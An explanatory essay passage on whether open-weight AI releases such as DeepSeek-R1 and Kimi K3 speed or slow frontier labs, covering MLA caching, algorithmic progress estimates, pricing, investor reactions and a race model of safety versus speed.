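DeepSeek's other method makes models cheaper to run. To write each word, a language model takes account of all the earlier text. For each earlier token, it computes keys, which help it find the relevant tokens, and values, which carry their content. It stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that reading it from memory quickly becomes the main limit on speed.

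Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the main step as

c = W h

where h is the long list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, W is a matrix the model learns in training, and c is a much shorter list. The model stores only c and a small extra key for the token's position. When it needs the full keys and values, it rebuilds them from c with other learned matrices.

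Zhao and colleagues compare the cache with the caches of two models that use an older method, in which groups of attention heads (parts of the model that look back at the text in parallel) share keys and values. The last column shows their figures scaled up to a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
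| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

Part of the sevenfold difference from Llama comes from the number of layers rather than from MLA. A model keeps a cache for each layer, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers to DeepSeek-V3's 61. Per layer, MLA's cache is about 3.6 times smaller. That is still a large saving, and it matters for training as well as for serving customers, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. A frontier laboratory that adopted MLA could generate longer attempts, or more of them, on the same hardware, unless it already had something as good.

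### Whether the leading companies used them

The most direct statement of intent came from Mark Zuckerberg. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he told Meta's investors that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" and added, "They have advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Griffin, 2025, *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI*). He didn't say which advances he meant, and the statement doesn't show whether Meta went on to use them. Even if it did, Meta was then a follower learning from another follower, and its next model, Llama 4, disappointed people.

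Public statements from frontier labs mostly played down DeepSeek's contribution. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on its way to o1. The dates support his main point. OpenAI released o1-preview four months before R1, so it didn't learn from R1 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason. But "core ideas" is too vague to show whether OpenAI had found GRPO's particular shortcut, which DeepSeek had published seven months before o1-preview, or anything like MLA. OpenAI also had an interest in seeming to be ahead.

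DeepSeek owed a good deal to earlier publications. GRPO is a modification of an algorithm from OpenAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of its techniques weren't new, though she considers combining them successfully a remarkable feat. Mixture of experts, for example, is a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Google researchers were already publishing on it in 2017, though Hindustan Times credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with big strides in the technique. Leading labs may therefore have already had most of the techniques and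 learned mainly which combinations worked.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week as Zuckerberg's remarks, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were about what one should expect. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by roughly four times a year, so DeepSeek-V3 should have cost about a quarter as much to train as American models developed a year earlier. He thought it was also weaker by about a factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year for improvements in algorithms, which would make the normal cost four to twelve times lower. Nobody has good enough numbers to say precisely whether DeepSeek beat the trend or fell short of it.

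DeepSeek's publications may have made a difference even if Amodei is right about the trend. The trend is the combined effect of many laboratories' ideas, some of which spread through papers. If everyone had kept those ideas secret, costs might have fallen by three times a year instead of four, and DeepSeek-V3 would then have looked like a breakthrough. Amodei argued that people had made too much of DeepSeek, but he credited it with innovations, including in the management of the key-value cache. He also expected American and Chinese laboratories to apply its efficiency gains to much larger training runs, which would speed up frontier progress.

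It is hard to check whether this happened, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, offers a rare look inside a leading company's model. It uses the older method of sharing keys and values, even though DeepSeek had first described MLA more than a year earlier. OpenAI may have preferred the older method or kept its best techniques out of a model that anyone could study.

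The leaders can also learn from each other in other ways. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers go home and discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends. One leader's method may reach the others this way before a follower publishes it. Lambert contrasts this with China, where laboratories deliberately build on one another's published innovations. He thinks this sharing is an immense advantage that American companies have no response to. If he is right, open publication may do more to help followers catch up with the frontier, and perhaps overtake it, than to help the companies already there.

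### What the weights add to the paper

A leading company that wants to use GRPO needs the formula and a few practical details, which are all in DeepSeek's papers. It can apply them to its own, stronger model. The papers also contain what it needs to use MLA, which a company would normally build into its next model from the start.

Open weights make a paper's claims easier to believe. Anyone could download R1 and test whether it was as good as DeepSeek reported, and researchers soon tried to repeat its training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face thinks these attempts show that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without copying OpenAI's answers. Such evidence helps a laboratory decide where to spend its computing, since it needn't establish for itself that an approach works. But a closed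 product can also show that something is possible. OpenAI's o1 showed the industry that models could improve by reasoning for longer, although OpenAI released neither its weights nor its recipe.

GRPO improves a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and few universities can pay for that training. Open weights let researchers outside the companies start from a trained model and apply GRPO to it. They can also use downloaded models to test changes to the architecture. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), for example, adapts MLA to models that DeepSeek did not develop.

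Some of this outside work has improved on the published methods. GRPO can push a model towards longer answers than necessary, and *OR Else* describes a correction called Dr. GRPO. A frontier laboratory using GRPO could adopt that fix for free. But the fix might be obvious to a company that had run GRPO at large scale for a few months, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

Arguments that this kind of work matters usually rest on the history of the field. In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert listed the open-weight models that researchers have used most, beginning with Meta's OPT in 2022, which came with a logbook of its training run. He argued that openness had led to much of the AI revolution and that a country that closes its models loses influence over the science. Özcan and colleagues likewise write that open-weight models enable breakthrough research, but they acknowledge that comprehensive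 evidence on the models' economic and social contributions is still limited. The history is also mostly about open papers rather than open weights. The Transformer, the design behind all of these language models, spread through a publication years before anyone could download a large chatbot.

### Closed products built on open weights

A company can also put open weights into a product it sells. The best-known case is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2, and within days users worked out that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this, and Lee Robinson, who works there, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

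A project like this could, in principle, push the frontier forward. Cursor had many programmers as users and a strong reason to make its model as good as possible at coding. Without Kimi K2.5, it would have had to pay for a base model of its own or choose another open one. If the result had been the best coding model in the world, the open release of K2.5 would have helped advance the frontier in coding, even though K2.5 itself was behind it.

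In Cursor's own comparison on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored clearly higher than Composer 2. Cursor gained a cheaper model that it controlled, which is a good example of spread. No closed product built on open weights is known to have taken a clear overall lead.

However, one product is weak evidence, and the share of computing that Cursor added matters. As reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's cost, a company that starts from open weights needs to copy less and can add more. A richer company than Cursor, with better data in some field, might surpass the frontier there.

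### Where algorithmic progress comes from

The *International AI Safety Report* says that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Outside ideas therefore matter a great deal if a large part of this algorithmic improvement comes from outside the leading companies.

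*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the most encouraging evidence for outside researchers. It lists 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing the original researchers needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training runs because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

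Barnett describes six examples in detail. Four came from universities, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention developed at Stanford, and the other two came from Google and Microsoft. Of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, only five were DeepSeek's own, and he suspects even this overstates DeepSeek's share because developers tend to cite themselves. Small groups have clearly contributed to open-weight models.

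This finding may not apply directly to the frontier. Barnett could study only open models, so he missed any innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had kept secret. He counted the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea still works in a large model. The computing power used to develop new ideas has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about a thousand H100s, more than most academic groups are likely to have.

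*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88% of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The other was the Chinchilla rule, which calls for training a model of a given size on much more text. From this estimate, which relies on extrapolation, the paper concludes that both changes help large models more than small ones, so their value grew because companies kept spending more on computing. Progress may therefore have come mostly from applying a few ideas at larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

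Both ideas came from Google's laboratories and reached the rest of the field through papers. DeepMind, which Google owned, never released Chinchilla's weights. This is good evidence that publication can speed up everyone, including the frontier, but poor evidence that open weights do. The evidence also ends in 2023, before GRPO and MLA, and covers only pre-training. Outsiders with open weights do much of their work in post-training, where experiments have usually been cheaper.

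*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to explore what happens if better algorithms help only at scale. Let T be training computing and A the quality of the algorithms. In its extreme example, capability is T × A as long as A is smaller than T, and stays at T² after that. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing unless T also rises. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but the model explains why an academic group might find an excellent trick for small models that is worthless to OpenAI. It also explains why a leading lab could gain more from a published idea than the researchers who published it, if the idea works best in models those researchers can't afford to train.

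We don't yet have enough data to tell how common each case is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as less computing for the same capability and as more capability for the same computing, but it had too few models of widely different sizes to test how progress depends on scale. We therefore can't conclude from Barnett that outsiders drive the frontier, or from the 88% figure that they don't.

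### How much time outside ideas could save

As a rough calculation, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year (the middle of the range, and the figure Barnett uses), and doubling either is worth the same. On a logarithmic scale, the leader advances by log 5 + log 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 a year. If a tenth of the algorithmic gain comes from open releases and the leader wouldn't have found it otherwise, then without them it would advance by only 2.60 a year. A year's progress would take 2.71 / 2.60 = 1.04 years, about 15 days longer.

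| Share of the leader's algorithmic gain that depends on open releases | Extra time per year of progress without them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 days |
| 25% | 41 days |
| 50% | 93 days |

Nobody has measured what share of frontier companies' progress comes from open-weight models and the research published with them. It seems to be above zero, since Amodei expected American laboratories to use DeepSeek's work, but far below half, since these companies have large research staffs and often had the same ideas first. The part that would disappear if developers published their papers without the weights must be smaller.

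The calculation leaves out hiring, which could make outside research matter more. Many of the people the companies hire learned the work on open models, so banning open weights might slow the leaders a few years later by leaving them fewer experienced researchers to recruit.

### When the laboratories' own models do the research

Closed laboratories increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write code and run experiments. Outside researchers can use only models that are sold or free to download. If the internal models become good at research, the closed laboratories will produce more ideas themselves, and the ideas outsiders publish will make up a smaller share of the total.

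In the example above, suppose internal models double the rate at which the leader finds its own improvements, while outside ideas arrive at the same rate as before. The time saved by open releases falls from 15 days a year to 11. The drop is limited because the growth in computing hasn't changed. Automation could also help the leader use outside ideas. A company with thousands of AI assistants could read every new paper and try every promising method. If automation doubled both the number of published ideas the leader could use and the rate at which it found its own, open releases would save it 22 days a year.

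Which of these is closer to the truth depends partly on whether research is limited by workers or by computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing is the bottleneck. In its model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on how much computing goes into experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find, and extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. The paper gives simplicity as one reason for this assumption. If the assumption is roughly right, a published result is valuable to a leader, however good its own models become, because somebody else has already run the experiments. The leader would still need to check the result at its own scale.

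If workers are the bottleneck, the leaders could pull away fairly quickly, which is what Kokotajlo has in mind when he says a year's lag would make a follower irrelevant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a limit even then, since a company can't fully use a sudden improvement in algorithms until it has the computing power to match. It also suggests that people short of computing power will tend to develop methods for small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. So as the largest models grow, more of what outsiders discover may be useful to people running small open models, and less of it to frontier companies.

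## Prices, profits and the incentive to train the next model

Some argue that open-weight releases slow frontier progress because free models leave closed companies with less money for training and less reason to spend it. In a LessWrong post, Jessica Taylor examined the incentive to spend on training with a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Taylor's model

Taylor imagines a single company that sells a closed model to identical customers. Everyone can use the best open model for free, so a customer pays the company only the difference in value between the closed model and the open one. She leaves out the cost of running the models, which she thinks tends to be small compared with revenue.

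Suppose there is one customer, who values the open model at 4 a day and the company's model at 10. The company charges the difference, 6 a day, and earns 600 in 100 days. If it trained an upgrade worth 14 a day, it could charge 10 a day and earn 1,000 in the same period, which is 400 more.

A better open model doesn't necessarily weaken the company's incentive to improve its own model. If the open model had been worth 8 from the start, the company would earn 200 without the upgrade and 600 with it. Both totals are lower by the same amount, so the upgrade would still add 400.

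The incentive to upgrade weakens when the open model overtakes the one the company already sells. Suppose the company learns that an open model worth 12 will arrive after day 50. If it doesn't upgrade, it earns 6 a day for 50 days, or 300 in total, and then nothing, because the free model is better than its own. If it upgrades, it earns 10 a day for the first 50 days and 2 a day for the next 50, or 600 in total. The upgrade now adds only 300.

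| Open model arriving after day 50 | Earned without the upgrade | Earned with the upgrade | Added by the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Worth 8 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Worth 12 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Worth 14 or more | 300 | 500 | 200 |

Taylor concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to train the next model or leave it unchanged. Under her model, the incentive mostly stays unchanged for companies at the frontier. Open models usually trail by several months, so a company that replaces its best model every few months will seldom be overtaken by a free one. Anthropic is one such company, and models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models are a greater threat to a company that needs a year or more to train its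 next model, or to a closed company that is itself behind.

### What the model leaves out

With the open model worth 12 on its way, the upgrade adds less than before, but a company that does nothing earns 300 instead of 600. A company that cares only about profit would ignore that fall and compare the 300 that the upgrade adds with the cost of training. But some managers who were content with 600 may train a new model rather than let their revenue halve, and they may worry that customers who leave won't come back. One reader of Taylor's post also pointed out that founders of successful start-ups tend to believe strongly in their own chances. They may take a long time to accept that the money will be hard to make, and in the meantime they push to stay ahead.

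Taylor's calculation also holds the cost of training fixed. Suppose training costs 350. Without the new open model, the upgrade brings in 400 and makes a profit of 50. With the open model, the upgrade brings in 300 and loses 50. But the open developer may also publish a method that makes training cheaper, and if the method cuts the cost by at least 50, the upgrade no longer loses money.

A saving of 50 is a seventh of the cost. If better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold each year, as in the rough calculation about outside ideas, open releases would have to supply about 14% of a year's improvement to save that much, and the company must not have been able to find any of that 14% itself. At 10% they would save it only 36, and at 25% they would save it 84. Without a measurement of the real share, we can't tell whether the saving would be more or less than 50. The effect also depends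 on what the developer publishes, since a paper without weights gives the leader the saving without adding a free competitor, while weights with an uninformative paper add the competitor without the saving.

The company may also have signed a long contract for chips, in which case it owes much of the 350 whether or not it trains the upgrade. Training would then mean giving up only what the chips could earn in another use, such as serving customers, so the company could go ahead even though the upgrade adds just 300. An open release would have its effect later, when the company decides how many chips to rent next time.

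Taylor's customers are all alike, but real ones differ in how much they care about quality. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, give each user a sensitivity s, so that a model of quality q at price p is worth sq − p to that user. They study a rival that distils from the leading company's model, but the same setup can be used to work out the effect of a cheap open model. Take 100 users whose sensitivities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A company with a model of quality 10 and no competitor earns the most, 250, by charging 5, at which half of the users buy. Now hosting companies start selling an open model of quality 6 for 2, which just covers their costs. If the company keeps its price at 5, it loses half its customers. It does better by cutting the price to about 3.33, at which two thirds of all users buy its model and it earns about 222.

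| | Earned with quality 10 | Earned with quality 14 | Added by the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 250 | 350 | 100 |
| Open model of quality 6 at price 2 | 222 | 312 | 90 |

Sen and colleagues hold the leading company's quality fixed, so they don't calculate the value of an upgrade themselves. In this example, even an open model that is far behind weakens the company's incentive to improve, but only slightly. A price cut of a third reduces the company's revenue by only 11% and its incentive to improve by a tenth. The calculation ignores the company's running costs, which would rise with the extra users.

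Cheap open models can also enlarge the closed company's market if they get more people using AI and some of those people go on to want something better. In Taylor's example, a third more customers would bring the value of the upgrade from 300 back to 400.

### Monopoly profit and the wish to escape rivals

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition encourages innovation. Schumpeter thought that firms innovate in the hope of a temporary monopoly, and Taylor's result belongs to this tradition. She notes that patents and copyright exist because people expect too little invention without them. Kenneth Arrow agreed in 1962 that people will invest too little in ideas that others can freely copy. But he also showed that a monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because its new product partly replaces its old one. In Taylor's example, a company with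 nothing to sell and no closed competitor would gain 10 a day from a model worth 14, while the company that already earns 6 a day would gain only 4.

In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors explained how competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. When firms are level with each other, tougher competition cuts their current profits by more than the profits they could make by pulling ahead, so they innovate to escape it. A firm that is far behind may give up, because competition has reduced the profit from catching up. Using data on British firms, they found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell.

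The same pattern can arise with Taylor's numbers if there are two closed companies. Suppose each sells a model worth 10, they avoid undercutting each other, and each serves the one customer half the time. If one upgrades to a model worth 14, the other cuts its price to zero to stay in the market, so the leader can charge at most 4.

| Value of the open model | Each earns per day while level | Leader earns per day after upgrading | Added over 100 days |
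|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training costs 250, neither company wants to upgrade when the open model is worth 4. Both want to when it is worth 8 or 10, but neither does when it is worth 12. An open model can therefore speed up the leaders while it is a little behind them and slow them down once it overtakes them.

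This depends on the two companies keeping their prices up before the open model arrives. If they were already undercutting each other, they earned almost nothing while level, so a weaker open model had no profits to take away. The upgrade then adds 400 until the open model passes 10, and open releases can only reduce the incentive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably somewhere in between. None of them has stayed on top for long, so they are close to level, and they also undercut each other. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other in September 2026.

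Another strand of theory covers races for a single prize, such as a patent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies it to three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Gan assumes that racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and calculates that a common limit on research would extend this to 69 months. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added, so they would slow to the same pace without a limit.

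Gan finds that more competitors make each laboratory race harder. Actual open releases share some of what a developer knows, usually late, but they also help more developers get near the frontier. In Gan's model, customers' payments don't affect the laboratories' decisions, and the figures describe a scenario rather than estimates of real companies. The model is most useful as a warning that partial openness may have the opposite effect of complete openness, not a weaker version of the same effect.

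### Prices since DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Releasing a model's weights also limits what its developer can charge, because any cloud company can sell access to the model. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other provider charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times.

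Kimi K3 offered a much smaller saving. Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 and $50 for Fable 5. K3 also generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the same tests, so Taboga compares the cost of running each model through Artificial Analysis's whole set. K3 cost $2,437, about 29% less than Sol and 57% less than Fable 5, while GLM-5.2, a weaker open model, cost $712.

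Closed companies have since cut their prices a good deal. The table lists the main 2026 changes in dollars per million tokens, from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) and Lazarevič's *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (small model) | 1.00 | 6.00 |
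| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| By October | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |

OpenAI's price cut to Luna is the best evidence that open models affect closed companies' prices. OpenAI announced the cut with a chart of quality against cost per task that included DeepSeek V4 Pro. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek's model on that chart. The cut came two weeks after Moonshot announced K3, but OpenAI chose to compare Luna with DeepSeek's cheaper model.

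The size of the cut also fits the theory, because open models are the closest substitutes in cheap, routine work. Sen and colleagues show that a company facing a cheap rival can respond by distilling its own model into a smaller one, which can drive the rival out or discourage it from distilling as much. Luna similarly lets OpenAI compete for low-priced work while charging more for its best models, whether or not OpenAI made it by distillation.

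But prices were falling quickly long before R1. Lazarevič cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. The research company Morningstar, quoted by TechCentral.ie, estimates that prices fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, or about sevenfold a year. Better chips and algorithms would bring prices down even without a rival. If a company's running costs fall as fast as its prices, it keeps the same percentage margin, so a price cut is weak evidence about its profits.

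The closed companies also push each other's prices down. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September 2026 conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic with helping businesses control their costs. Nobody has separated the effect of the open models from that of the cheaper closed ones.

Some customers still seem willing to pay several times as much for a somewhat better model. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. Open models reached about 90% of closed models'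 performance on benchmarks, but closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens. Part of the premium pays for reliability, support and avoiding the trouble of switching, and better benchmark scores for open models would not reduce that part.

Competition from open models may hurt other open developers more than closed ones. PYMNTS reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut prices again in October 2026 when Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection released open models, and that MiniMax claimed a 70% cost reduction. One of the speakers in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia can afford to give models away because its main aim is to sell chips. A company in that position doesn't need its models to earn anything, so it will keep pushing prices down however little profit is left.

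### How investors reacted

If investors believe that open releases make training models less profitable, they should lower their valuations of the companies that train them. Two studies have looked for signs of this in financial markets.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight. It compared American bond yields 15 trading days before and after each release, adjusting for overlapping releases and the general trend. The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The fall is unlikely to be chance, but the rise is closer to the borderline of statistical significance. The difference between the two is the most reliable result, and it held when Björkegren left out individual releases and changed the length of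 the window.

Investors usually demand higher yields when they expect faster growth, more inflation or more borrowing. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead many ordinary firms to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would spread the use of AI without necessarily affecting the frontier. He also notes that investors may see open releases as raising the chance of very good or very bad outcomes. He found no clear difference between models near the frontier and models far behind it, or between Chinese and other open models, so an open model's distance from the leaders doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

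Share prices bear more directly on the question, but he found little clear effect on them. Between 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When he added 2025, the difference became slightly positive for Google and Amazon, and many of the estimates were too noisy to distinguish from zero. His sample left out Moonshot and Zhipu and ended before K3.

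Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, studied only two releases, R1 and K3, and measured price changes over a few days around each.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
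| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

After DeepSeek released R1, investors mainly sold shares in companies that make or use advanced chips. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and Taboga thinks investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips than they had assumed. They were reacting more to the low training costs than to the open weights, so a closed company that announced the same costs might have caused much of the same fall in share prices.

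K3 came with no such claim, and the largest share-price losses were at Zhipu and MiniMax, which also publish their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish open models too, but they have other businesses, and their shares moved much less. This suggests that a strong open model mostly takes value from developers selling something similar. Followers such as Zhipu may then find it harder to raise money, which would slow them while the leaders carry on.

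The small falls for OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence in either direction. Neither company had listed its shares, so Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may trade and prices can be unreliable. Both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and the July one also included renewed hostilities between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. Taboga presents his figures as descriptive, not as estimates of the releases' effects. Even if a release did cause a fall, the fall would show only what investors believed that week, and their apparent fear about chips after R1 turned out to be wrong.

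### Revenue and spending since January 2025

Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, took in $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga explains the rise partly by the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of the total fell from 64% to 23% because use of open models grew even faster. If open models had not enlarged the market, use of closed models could well have been lower in July 2026, even if they had kept their 64% share.

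Anthropic is the best test case for the braking view, because it sells little besides its models and has published its accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports another $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing its notes as its shares became more valuable. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months and $131 billion on hand.

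Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that on computing. Its firm contracts signed since late 2025 total at least $417 billion. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a figure of $475 billion over the next decade, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, about what the first figure would be if it included cancellable and planned contracts. Even the lowest figure equals almost 13 years of revenue at the early-2026 rate. These commitments suggest that Anthropic does not expect free models to make training pointless, although it warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

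Investors became less enthusiastic in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the expected valuation for its listing fell from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. Even at 45% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz mostly blames factors other than the braking mechanism, including customers' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, a closed competitor, although open models were gaining ground at Vercel in the same months.

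None of this shows that open releases have increased spending on the frontier. Much of the growth came from coding agents, and Claude Code, the product that did most to create that market, was closed. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Competition among closed developers also gave them plenty of reason to spend. Some contracts were signed before K3 came out. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon three months earlier, in April 2026.

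Spending on chips is also a poor measure of spending on training, because companies need chips to answer customers' requests too. When cheaper models lead people to make many more requests, a company's total chip bill could double while its spending on the next model stays the same. Ball's claim is about spending on the next model, which neither Nvidia's sales nor Anthropic's contracts show.

The contracts also don't show what Anthropic would have spent without open rivals. It might have charged more, raised more money and signed contracts for $600 billion, in which case open rivals reduced its spending to the observed $417 billion. It might equally have felt less pressure and signed for $300 billion, in which case they increased it.

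Comparing companies could help show whether free competitors discourage training. If they do, Anthropic's training spending should fall relative to Google's after strong open releases, because Google doesn't need model sales to pay for training. The effect should be larger when an open model comes close to Anthropic's best. Testing this would require each company's quarterly spending on training alone, and a way to account for customers won from and lost to closed rivals over the same period.

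## Release dates and safety margins at the closed laboratories

A closed company that faces a strong free rival could keep its training budget the same but launch a finished model earlier or test it for fewer weeks. Bostrom's 2017 worry about openness depended on this kind of response, which he had helped to model mathematically four years earlier.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

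c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then causes a disaster four times in five.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

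Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no more than Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without losing its lead. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can be 40% safe if its lead is 0.2 and 60% safe if its lead is 0.3.

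Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n with n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e × n).

Adding teams makes every team less careful. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

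The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

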